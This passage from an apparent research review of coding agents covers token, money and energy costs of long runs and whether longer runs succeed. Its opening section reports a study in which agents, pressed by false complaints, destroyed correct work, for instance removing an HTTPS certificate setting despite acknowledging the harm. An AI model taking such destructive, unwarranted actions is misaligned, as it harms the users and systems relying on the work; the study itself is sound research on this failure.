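A false complaint can also pressure an agent to change correct work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, put 14 models in Claude Code and gave them 365 tasks from six domains. Each run began with correct work, which was either supplied or produced by the agent. A message or a file then blamed that work for a problem it hadn't caused. The agent had files that explained why the work was done that way, but the facts that would disprove the complaint were in outside systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. To measure damage, the researchers replayed later events, such as visits to a website, on whatever the agent left behind.

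In one task, a team leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for a certificate mismatch. No replacement certificate was available, so removing the setting would stop the site from using HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but removed the setting anyway. Given the same evidence, three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

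Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models often cited the evidence for their work first and then changed it anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did in more than half of its damaging runs. Complaints in the project's own context files were especially effective, and in 39.7% of those runs the agent accepted the blame and damaged the work.

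Having just checked the work did little to stop agents from damaging it. Agents that had built and verified the work in the same session did about as much damage on average as agents that had inherited it with saved evidence, and they used the evidence to resist a complaint 7 percentage points less often. The harness mattered for some models. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 48% and 50% in all four harnesses.

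These rates are far higher than in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with false alarms, where only about 2% of the needless repair rounds broke correct code. The difference is probably that Cuadron and Gupta's agents could run the code they had written, while Mao and colleagues designed their tasks so that no local check could show whether the work was right. Mao and colleagues' tasks also extend beyond programming and often invite a drastic step, such as deleting a file or undoing a change. The 2% rate is therefore a better guide to ordinary coding with runnable tests, and the higher rates are a better guide to work on settings and services whose effects can't be checked locally.

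Mao and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the damage, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. Without protection, the agents did damage in 41.9% of runs. Instructing them to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. When the harness blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time, the rate was 11.9%. But every complaint in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored them all would have scored perfectly. How often these safeguards would delay a needed correction has not been measured.

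## What does a longer run cost in tokens, money and energy?

When an agent keeps checking a finished patch, the harness resends the whole context at every step, so even a one-line test command late in a run makes the model process everything that came before it. The cost depends on how fast the context grows, what the provider charges for text it has already processed, and how much the harness adds.

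### How input grows with the number of steps

Suppose the context holds c tokens at the first step and grows by a tokens per step, as the model's output and the results of its actions join the record. The first step reads c tokens, the second c + a, the third c + 2a. A run of S steps then reads, in total,

S·c + a·S(S − 1)/2

input tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with its square, so in a very long run, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

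Cim and colleagues recorded context sizes along with patches. In Qwen3-Coder's solved runs on SWE-bench Verified, the median step was 30 for the first correct patch and 48 for the end of the run, and the context was a median of 30% larger at the end than at the first correct patch. As an illustration, a context that starts at 31,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step would reach 60,000 at step 30 and 78,000 at step 48. The starting size and growth rate are not measurements, but were chosen to match the 30% increase. With these values, a run uses 1.365 million input tokens over 30 steps and 2.616 million over 48. The last 18 steps are 37.5% of the run but account for 48% of the input tokens.

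Laguna-XS.2 worked much longer after its first correct patch, and its context grew by 78% between median steps 38 and 95. That is consistent with a context that starts at 36,000 tokens and grows by the same amount each step. In that case, the last 57 steps, 60% of the run, would account for 74% of the input tokens.

Growth of 1,000 tokens per step looks reasonable given measured rates. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5.3-Flash's context grew by a median of 648 to 937 tokens per step, depending on the harness, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 1,037 to 1,308. The starting value of 31,000 tokens is too high for a real first step, where GLM-5.3-Flash's context was between 1,400 and 17,100 tokens. Real contexts probably grow quickly while the agent reads files and more slowly afterwards, rather than at a constant rate.

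The formula also stops applying once the harness compresses the context. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code compressed it at a median of 168,000 tokens. mini-SWE-agent never compresses, so its runs end when the context exceeds the model's limit.

### From tokens to dollars

Few users pay full price for all that input, because providers store text they have already processed and charge less to read it again. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, split the cost of one step into four parts:

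cost = p_u·U + p_w·W + p_r·R + p_o·O

For each step, U is the number of uncached input tokens (new text that the provider doesn't store), W is cache writes (new text that it does store), R is cache reads (text stored at an earlier step), and O is output, including reasoning tokens. Each p is the price of one token of that type, and a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) adds a term for tools that charge separately, such as a paid web search.

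OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for uncached input, $10 for a cache write that lasts 30 minutes, $0.40 for a cache read and $40 for output. The example assumes that the model writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens each step adds and that the other 700 come from tool results. With caching, the first step writes 31,000 tokens to the cache, and every later step writes 1,000 and reads the rest. The 200-step row extends the example to a long run.

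| Steps | Input read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Cache reads as a share of the cached cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.365 million | $11.28 | $1.48 | 35% |
| 48 | 2.616 million | $21.50 | $2.37 | 43% |
| 200 | 26.1 million | $211.20 | $15.05 | 69% |

Caching cuts the cost of the 48-step run by 89% and reduces the share spent on later steps. The last 18 steps account for 48% of the bill without caching, about the same as their share of the input, but 37.5% with caching, the same as their share of the steps. The cost per step still rises, from 3.4 cents at step 2 to 5.3 cents at step 48, but the first step costs 32 cents because it stores the whole starting context, which offsets the rise. At this length, the cost of extra checking is roughly proportional to the number of steps. The quadratic growth becomes noticeable in longer runs, where 200 steps cost more than six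 times as much as 48, though there are only about four times as many.

Park and colleagues found the same trend in recorded runs. Cache reads made up 13% to 30% of the cost in runs with short contexts and 53% to 73% in those with long ones. Among runs with similar context sizes, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much, because each call is billed for reading the context again. Benchmarks probably understate this because their runs are short. In two public collections of Claude Code and Codex sessions, the averages were 84 and 87 steps per session. On the coding and terminal benchmarks that Park and colleagues ran, the averages ranged from 8 to 72 steps, depending on the model.

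The result also depends on the size of the cache discount, which has grown. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cache read costs 10% of the input price on most Claude models and 5% on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $0.20 for cache reads and $8 for input on that model, or 2.5%. In the 48-step example, cache reads make up 60% of the cost at Anthropic's October 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, and 27% at Fable 5.2's if its cache writes cost Anthropic's usual 1.25 times the input price. A long context still adds to the cost, but each reading of it costs less than it did a year ago.

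A slow check can cost much more than a quick one with the same token count, because the agent's cached context may expire while it waits. Anthropic's cheaper cache write lasts five minutes and costs 1.25 times the input price, while one that lasts an hour costs 2 times. An agent using the five-minute cache may therefore have to write its whole context again after waiting ten minutes for a test suite. At step 30 of the example, with a write price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost about 59 cents instead of 2 cents for a cache read, and one such pause would raise the $2.37 bill by about a quarter.

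The example can also be measured by cost per solved task, which is Weinberger and Hozez's main measure. Continuing from step 30 to step 48 raises the cost of a run by 60%, and Qwen3-Coder didn't solve nearly enough extra tasks to make up for that. By the earlier estimate from Cim and colleagues' data, it would have solved 36% of tasks by stopping after its first edit and 44% by stopping when it chose. If every run had the example's lengths and prices, each solved task would cost $4.12 with the early stop and $5.39 with the later one. Each additional solved task would cost about $11, though, and most employers would pay that to save an hour of a developer's time.

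### Where eight models spent their tokens

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models in OpenHands four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Input tokens made up most of the total. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found the same pattern outside benchmarks. In five weeks of records from the software company JetBrains, the median agent call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

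Bai and colleagues summarize their results by saying that agentic tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as reasoning about code or chatting about it. On average, they measured 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning task and 1,200 times as many as a chat with several turns, so 1,000 is best read as a round figure for the scale. They describe the growth of input as exponential. If the context grows steadily, total input grows with the square of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth but still enough to produce gaps of this size over dozens of steps.

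The same task can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, but that is the extreme. Typically, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The typical ratio would be larger with more runs per task, since a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long run. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that input accounts for most of the tokens and that runs on the same task vary widely.

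Bai and colleagues divided Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases and counted the rounds, or steps, in each.

| Phase | What the agent does | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Plans, prepares the environment, first reproduces the bug | 10% |
| Explore | Searches and reads code, looks for the cause | 30% |
| Fix | Edits, debugs, refines the patch | 34% |
| Validate | Runs tests and checks for broken functions | 17% |
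| Closeout | Final checks, cleaning up, summary | 10% |

Checking after the fix takes up to a quarter of the steps, and an unknown part of the Fix phase is repair. Cache reads used the most tokens and cost the most money in every phase. Since Validate and Closeout come last, when the context is longest, they probably account for a larger share of cache-read costs than of steps.

Costs jump at steps where the agent takes in new text or writes a lot of it. In a 31-step run on a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the cost of rereading rose smoothly, but steps 23 and 28 were expensive because the agent ran tests and the results entered the context as fresh input. Step 17 was expensive because the model wrote a test script, and step 31 because it wrote a summary of its fix. A check thus costs money when the agent writes it, when its output arrives, and at every later step that rereads that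 output. A 5,000-token test log that arrives at step 10 of the 48-step example costs 5 cents to store and another 7 cents to reread. If it arrives at step 40, the rereading costs a little over 1 cent.

Two of the price figures in Bai and colleagues' study don't match the providers' lists. In discussing Sonnet 4.5, they say an output token costs about 80 times as much as a cache read. That is the ratio for GPT-5, which charged $10 per million output tokens and $0.125 per million cache reads. Sonnet 4.5 charged $15 and $0.30, a ratio of 50. The correction slightly strengthens their finding, because it makes cache reads more expensive relative to output. Their formula also bills GPT-5's cached input at 0.2 of the input price, but the prices printed beside it give 0.1. If they calculated GPT-5's costs this way, they overstated them and understated its cost advantage over the other models. Neither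 error affects the token counts.

Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The eight models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved as on the 100 they all failed. Every model used more tokens on the tasks they all failed, but the increase was less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2. The section "Do longer runs succeed more often?" covers whether a model succeeds more often on the same task in runs that use more tokens.

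### Agents' forecasts of their own bills

If the cost of a run were predictable, a user could decide in advance whether a task is worth attempting. Human estimates of difficulty are a poor guide to that cost. SWE-bench Verified labels each task with the estimated time a developer would need, and the rank correlation between that label and the tokens used was only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task labelled as taking over an hour.

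Bai and colleagues then asked agents to estimate, phase by phase, how many tokens they would need to fix a bug. Each agent could read the repository and run its tests, but did not fix the bug. The prompt included one worked example. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Most models predicted input tokens less well, and these make up most of the bill. Every model underestimated its token use, most severely on the long runs where a warning would be most useful.

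The worked example predicted about 1.3 million tokens, which might have drawn the agents' estimates towards that number. To test this, the researchers removed the example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the underestimates got worse while the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The forecasts also cost money. GPT-5.2's forecasts used under 6% as many tokens as the task itself and Sonnet 4.5's used 32%, but those of Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens as the task. Forecasts of this quality might flag the tasks likely to be expensive, but they aren't accurate enough to set a budget.

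### How much the harness adds

Liu and Han tested how much the harness matters when the model is fixed. Unlike most comparisons, theirs included a control in which they ran the same harness again with nothing changed. On their hardest set, the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that developers rated at an hour or more, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness led consistently across seven models. The table gives the average cost per attempt on those 45 tasks, with the share solved in brackets. The first three rows average two runs per harness, and the Opus row shows one. Chinese models are priced in yuan, so costs are comparable only within a row.

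| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Dearest ÷ cheapest, per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.95 (46%) | ¥1.02 (42%) | ¥0.54 (40%) | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.64 (52%) | ¥3.67 (56%) | ¥2.02 (50%) | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | ¥0.31 (52%) | ¥0.35 (46%) | ¥0.41 (60%) | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 (80%) | $0.39 (82%) | $0.39 (84%) | 1.1 |

Liu and Han trace the differences to the three quantities in the growth formula. The first, c, includes the instructions and tool definitions that a harness sends with every call, which come to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The second, a, depends on what the harness keeps in the record, and Claude Code appears to keep the model's reasoning as well as its visible output. The third, S, is the number of steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took about 88 steps per task,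 so its instructions and tool definitions alone added almost 1.5 million input tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps mattered more. mini-SWE-agent sent the fewest tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each call, but it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens overall.

Park and colleagues found a similar result on 100 tasks from three benchmarks. Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as a bare harness whose only tool for doing the work was a command line, with similar success. Many of the extra instructions concern the user's experience, such as how to present results in the terminal, which a benchmark doesn't score.

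Other studies report much larger gaps. On 24 short coding tasks, Weinberger and Hozez found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as the lighter harness PI.DEV, at comparable success rates. Claude Code's fixed instructions were 12 to 15 times as long, and it took 2 to 7 times as many turns. The agent adds little context on a short task, so the fixed instructions make up a larger share of the tokens than on the long tasks in Liu and Han's set. About half of the tool calls in Claude Code ran tests, compared with 22% in PI.DEV. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses on 50 tasks, with success rates 0 to 8 points apart. They equate this with a 40-fold difference in spending if all else is equal, which is seldom the case. The difference in money is much smaller if most of the extra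 tokens are cache reads.

Cost can rise even when token counts fall. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to find out what was missing.

Weinberger and Hozez also compared the cost of runs with and without redundant checks. A language model that didn't know which prompt a run had used read the agents' reasoning in 2,801 runs and counted how often they re-verified something already settled. Compared with runs that had no redundant checks, the median cost was 1.5 times as high for runs with one, 2.4 times for runs with two, and 18 times for runs with three or more, while success stayed about the same. Checking can't explain all of the 18-fold difference, because those runs made only 2.5 times as many tool calls. Even if cost grew with the square of the number of calls, it would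 be only about 6 times as high. Those runs probably came disproportionately from expensive models or harder tasks. But the smaller ratios are plausible, and the tasks were easy enough (baseline success was 96.5% in one set of runs) that extra checks had few errors to catch.

### Energy and computing time

Most users see only the price of a run, but each extra step also uses electricity and time. Researchers have measured these for only a few coding agents, nearly all of them small open models run on the researchers' own machines.

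The clearest figure comes from *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on consumer devices. It ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent solved 18.8% of tasks. A run could take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 model calls. The average failed run used about 3 watt-hours, or 3% of a large laptop battery. That is almost nine times the energy of a failed attempt at answering a question from the web. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a failed run costs less than a tenth of a cent.

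*AgentStop* attributes nearly 60% of the energy to the first ten steps, although the caption of the corresponding figure says 80%. Both shares are far higher than the token formula would suggest, since the first ten steps of the illustrative 50-step run read only 13% of the input. A likely explanation is that a local machine also keeps the context it has processed, so it uses most of its energy on new text, much of which arrives at the start. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), which adds a persistent search agent to a coding system, likewise attributes its energy savings to fewer output tokens. If this holds generally, late checks use a smaller share of a run's energy than of its input tokens, unless the agent writes long scripts or reads long test logs.

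Failed attempts also add heavily to the energy used per solved task. *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026) measures energy per verified completion, which is like cost per solved task but in joules instead of dollars. In one setting, four agents shared a graphics processor and made 48 attempts at repository tasks. The median attempt took 31.5 turns, but ten ran to the limit of 250, and only six of the 48 succeeded. The energy per success was therefore that of eight average attempts. The measurements covered the processors and the graphics board, but not everything the machine draws from the socket.

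*SWEnergy* (2025) measures the same two components for small Gemma and Qwen models that repair bugs. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared agent set-ups on three hardware platforms and found that more complex set-ups generally use more energy, by an amount that depends on the hardware. This is consistent with extra agents and review rounds using more energy, but it doesn't separate useful checks from redundant ones.

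Time is easier to observe than energy and follows some of the same patterns. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, runs with three or more redundant checks took three times as long as runs with none. The harness can also slow each step. When Liu and Han served Qwen models on their own machines, each step took about twice as long because of how Claude Code's requests used the cache.

None of this gives a reliable figure for the electricity used by a run of Claude Code or Codex with a frontier model. The laptop measurements can't simply be scaled up by the number of tokens or the price, because frontier models are much larger than the ones measured and run in data centres that serve many users at once, and because token prices reflect commercial decisions as well as power use.

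## Do longer runs succeed more often?

A longer run costs more, so it matters whether it is also more likely to produce a working patch. Length here means the number of steps or tokens in a whole run. The section "Does making the model reason harder pay off?" covers how much the model reasons within each step.

The simplest comparison suggests that longer runs do worse. Majgaonkar and colleagues studied three agents on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the same parent benchmark. Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones on both benchmarks.

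| Agent | Failed runs longer by, Lite | Failed runs longer by, Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | 31.0% | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | 56.6% | 50.7% |

Failed runs also varied more in length. For OpenHands on Verified, the standard deviation was twice as large for failures as for successes. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that some runs fail fairly quickly while others continue for a very long time.

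Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, measured how many tokens these failures used. They ran five repair systems with three inexpensive models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent with GPT-4o mini used the most tokens, averaging 8.9 million when it failed and 1.9 million when it succeeded. It solved only five of the 50 tasks. Counting the failures, it used about 82 million tokens per solved task, and only 2% of those went into runs that succeeded.

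This case is extreme partly because Fan and colleagues limited the runs by cost. They gave SWE-agent one dollar per task, and GPT-4o mini is so cheap that the average failed run made 192 model calls. With Qwen3-32B in the same harness, failed runs used 519,000 tokens and solved runs used 383,000.

The gap was much smaller in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence instead of letting the model decide when to stop. It locates the fault, writes several candidate patches and picks one by running tests. It made about 80 calls per task with every model, and slightly more when it succeeded than when it failed. Its failed runs used 1.07 to 1.46 times as many tokens as its solved ones, compared with 1.4 to 8 times as many in OpenHands and SWE-agent. Much of the extra length of failed runs therefore seems to come from the open-ended loop, in which a struggling agent keeps going.

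Step limits also strengthen the link between longer runs and failure. A run that reaches the limit is as long as a run can be, and it usually fails because the agent hadn't finished. But task difficulty probably distorts the comparison most, since agents work longer on hard tasks and also fail them more often.

### Solved runs are longer on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's solved runs, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so the failed runs were longer partly because their tasks were harder.

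Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task. Every agent solved 29 of the 500 tasks and none solved 55, leaving 416 that some agents solved and others failed. On those 416, solved runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, so solved runs were 11% longer. (They report 10% because they divide the gap by the longer figure.) Solved runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%.

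An invented example shows how both results can be true. A careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt an easy task and a hard task 100 times. For simplicity, all of an agent's runs on a given task have the same length.

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 20 steps, solves 95% | 15 steps, solves 85% |
| Hard task | 60 steps, solves 50% | 45 steps, solves 20% |

For each agent, failed runs are much longer than solved runs. The careful agent's failed runs average 56 steps and its solved runs 34, because 50 of its 55 failures are on the hard task. The hasty agent's failed runs average 40 steps and its solved runs 21.

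When the same runs are grouped by task, solved runs are longer on average than failed ones. On the easy task, solved runs average 17.6 steps and failed runs 16.3, because most of the failures come from the hasty agent. On the hard task, the averages are 55.7 and 50.8.

Length has no effect on success in this example, since an agent's runs on a given task are equally long whether they succeed or fail. The first pattern comes from the difference between the tasks and the second from the difference between the agents. Length could also affect success in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, but neither of their comparisons can isolate that effect.

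### Reading first and checking more

If the agents that solve more tasks also take more steps, some of the extra steps may come before their first edit. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across the 19 agents, those that started editing later tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68). An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 first edited at step 9.4 on average, while one built on the much older Claude 3 Opus edited immediately. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps on edits tended to solve fewer tasks, and this correlation was even stronger (−0.78).

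Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on checking also tended to solve more tasks, though the correlation was weaker (0.50). That share ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%. The agent with the lowest share, the harness Trae with the model Doubao, still solved 78% of the tasks. Its model may rarely have needed to test its patches, or the text rules that classify steps may have missed its checks.

These correlations rest on 19 agents, using models from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Newer models read more before editing, check more and solve more tasks, so the habits could be a side effect of better training. Mehtiyev and Assunção's other results suggest that the model matters most. Changing the model within SWE-agent changed the share of solved tasks by up to 51.5 percentage points, whereas switching Claude 4 Sonnet from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised it by only 3.8 points.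 That switch also raised the median run from 56 steps to 60, a change too small to support much of a claim about length in either direction.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent edits too early. Their data make this doubtful, because agents hardly varied their habits from task to task. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, whatever its size, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands always waited until about step 9.5. The strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checking, however large the required change. An early edit may therefore identify a weak agent, but it would not distinguish that agent's successful runs from its failed ones.

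### The same agent on the same task

Comparing several runs by one agent on the same task removes both distortions. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every task, ranked each set of four runs by cost, and compared the success rate at each rank with that of the cheapest runs.

Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When runs were ranked by output tokens instead, success declined at the higher ranks. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, for little or no gain in success. The small initial rise may mean that some of the cheapest runs stopped too soon.

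In the same data set, the answer depends on what is compared. Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates. Models that used more tokens generally did better, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scored well with few tokens, and Kimi K2 used the most tokens and scored lowest. Across runs of one model on one task, success barely varied with token use.

In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Bai and colleagues interpret this as redundant work that lengthens the context without progress. That is plausible, but a run with more actions will almost inevitably contain more repeats, and looking at a file again after editing it can be a sensible check. Differences between models are more informative because they appear on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved. On those tasks, about half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 were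 repeats, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made fewer file actions and repeated fewer of them.

Even this comparison doesn't show that making runs longer would leave the success rate unchanged, because nobody assigned the runs their lengths. A run may be long because the agent made a mistake at the start, which also lowers its chance of success. The extra steps could then help a little and still appear useless.

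### Larger jobs

All of these results come from small bug fixes, with an average of 11.6 changed lines per task in SWE-bench Verified. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has 500 tasks whose reference solutions average 1,040 lines across 10.9 files. Some tasks need information from other repositories or knowledge of a scientific field. Others require the agent to move a project to a new version of a library, or to write a whole repository of about 3,500 lines from a written description. Writing a repository takes far more output than a one-line fix, whether or not the agent succeeds, so run length in a mixed workload largely reflects the size of the job.

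Additional work did help in one case on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness averaged 48.5 points out of 100 with the default prompt and 56.7 with a prompt that encouraged it to search the web while coding. The score rose by 19.4 points on bugs in scientific software and by 8.9 on bugs that depend on other repositories, but by only 0.1 on building a repository from a description, where the agent already has the specification. Searching adds steps, which seem to help when they bring in information the agent could not have found in the code. The gains were limited because agents often failed to turn what they found into changes that worked with the installed versions.

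### What a step count can't show

A user watching a run usually wants to know whether to let it continue. They can't tell from the average success rate of long runs, because many of the easy successes stop before step 40, so the runs that reach it are a selected group.

The quantity that matters is the chance of success from the present step onwards. Let λ_u be the chance that a run with no correct patch so far finds one at step u. If the run has reached step t and has r steps left, it will find a correct patch with probability

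1 − (1 − λ_(t+1)) × (1 − λ_(t+2)) × … × (1 − λ_(t+r)).

A fresh run with the same r steps succeeds with probability F(r), the share of all runs that find a correct patch within r steps. Continuing the current run is better if its chance of succeeding within r more steps is higher than F(r).

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) measured when correct patches appear by running the hidden tests for the requested change after every agent action, out of the agent's sight. In the first experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each attempted seven tasks from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, five times per task. Both used mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 30 model calls. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's published counts.

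| | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a correct patch within 30 calls | 29 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Runs still without one after call 16 | 6 | 27 |
| Of those, runs that found one by call 30 | 0 | 16 |

On the same tasks and in the same harness, Luna runs that had no correct patch after 16 calls failed, while most such DeepSeek runs soon succeeded. Restarting at call 16 therefore raised Luna's success rate slightly, from 82.9% to 85.1%, but cut DeepSeek's from 68.6% to 26.3%. Jain and Vedam calculated these rates by recombining the recorded runs, not by running new ones.

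Luna's small gain came from a single failed run on a task that its other four runs had solved. It disappeared when Jain and Vedam added 12 more tasks, and restarting at call 16 left the overall rate 0.2 points lower than letting runs continue. They also prove that no rule based only on elapsed steps can be right in every case. If no correct patch has appeared by step 16, the agent should continue when that kind of task always takes 17 steps, but stop when it can only succeed at once or never. Someone who sees only that no correct patch has appeared can't tell which case applies.

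Jain and Vedam tested whether a higher call limit would help Luna solve the hardest tasks. They chose four tasks that Luna had failed in all five of its runs with a 30-call limit, then gave Luna 20 new runs on these tasks with a limit of 60. One run succeeded, at call 17. Sixteen runs continued past call 30, and none of them found a correct patch.

This was not quite a fair test of longer work, because 17 of the 20 runs ended when the model sent three invalid tool requests in a row. In a second experiment, the harness cleared the conversation when this happened, but kept the edited code and let the model continue. Every run then used all 60 calls. None of the 20 solved its task, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. With so few tasks and runs, a rare late success remains possible, but doubling the length didn't turn these failures into successes.

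One of those four tasks, sympy-21930, is also one of 12 that all of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents failed, even though each reference fix changes at most ten lines in one file. Their best agents found the right file on all 12 and edited it on 10, but usually fixed the problem in the wrong place. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-resolution screens and saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time a user saves and reloads the figure. The reference fix restores the original value before saving, in three lines. The best agent worked for 61 steps and changed four display files to prevent the doubling itself.

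More steps would help such an agent only if they led it to question where the fix belongs. Some of these tasks may also be unfair, since OpenAI found many flawed tests when it audited hard tasks from this benchmark.

### Resuming runs from the middle

Researchers can estimate the value of a step by restoring the agent's environment to the moment after it, letting the agent continue many times and counting the successes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 100 steps.

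Shen and colleagues first ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Failures on the other 45 are more informative, because the agent was able to solve those tasks but sometimes didn't. The researchers therefore chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times.

For each chosen run, the researchers repeated the recorded commands in a fresh container, checked that the outputs matched the original, and saved the container at regular points. From each point, the agent received the original record with nothing added and continued at least eight times, with new random choices and its remaining steps. The 47 runs they completed took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

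In each failed run, the agent's chance of success started at its usual rate on the task and ended at zero. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step where it happened was usually a read, such as opening a file or searching the code. In a Matplotlib task, the agent ran a search command at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Of 32 continuations started just before that step, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 started just after it did. The agent's chance of success was reliably below 15% a median of six steps after the largest drop.

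In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. The location of the largest drop is also imprecise. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it identified the exact step in only 28% of trials.

The timing roughly agrees with Zhao and colleagues' study of terminal runs, in which annotators also placed the decisive error early in the run. But Shen and colleagues' results raise doubts about identifying errors by reading the record of a run. They asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the agent's chances of success just before and just after the 95 distinct steps they marked. The chances didn't fall at 64 of those steps. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of 10 measured steps.

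The curves fall because Shen and colleagues studied only failed runs, in which the chance of success must end at zero. A successful run on the same task starts at the same chance and climbs to 100%. Across all of an agent's runs, the rises and falls cancel out, because the chance of success at any step is the average over all the ways the run can continue. The falling curves therefore don't mean that steps do harm on average.

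A more useful question is whether the agent should submit, continue or start again. Before the first edit there is nothing to submit, so continuing beats stopping whenever any chance of success remains. Once the patch is correct, further steps can only lower the agent's benchmark score (see "What happens when an agent keeps working after its code is right?"). In between, the agent often has to choose between continuing and starting again.

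Shen and colleagues tested whether to continue a run or start a fresh one. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, they found a point at which a fresh run with only the remaining steps should succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing. That point came at step 7 on average. They started 240 fresh runs with those remaining steps, and 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing.

Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at these points would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that the rule never interrupts a run that is going to succeed. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower it by 7 points. Finding the restart points took hundreds of continuations per run, so the 13-point gain shows how much a very good signal would help. The affected tasks make up only 14% of the 150, so the gain is about two points overall.

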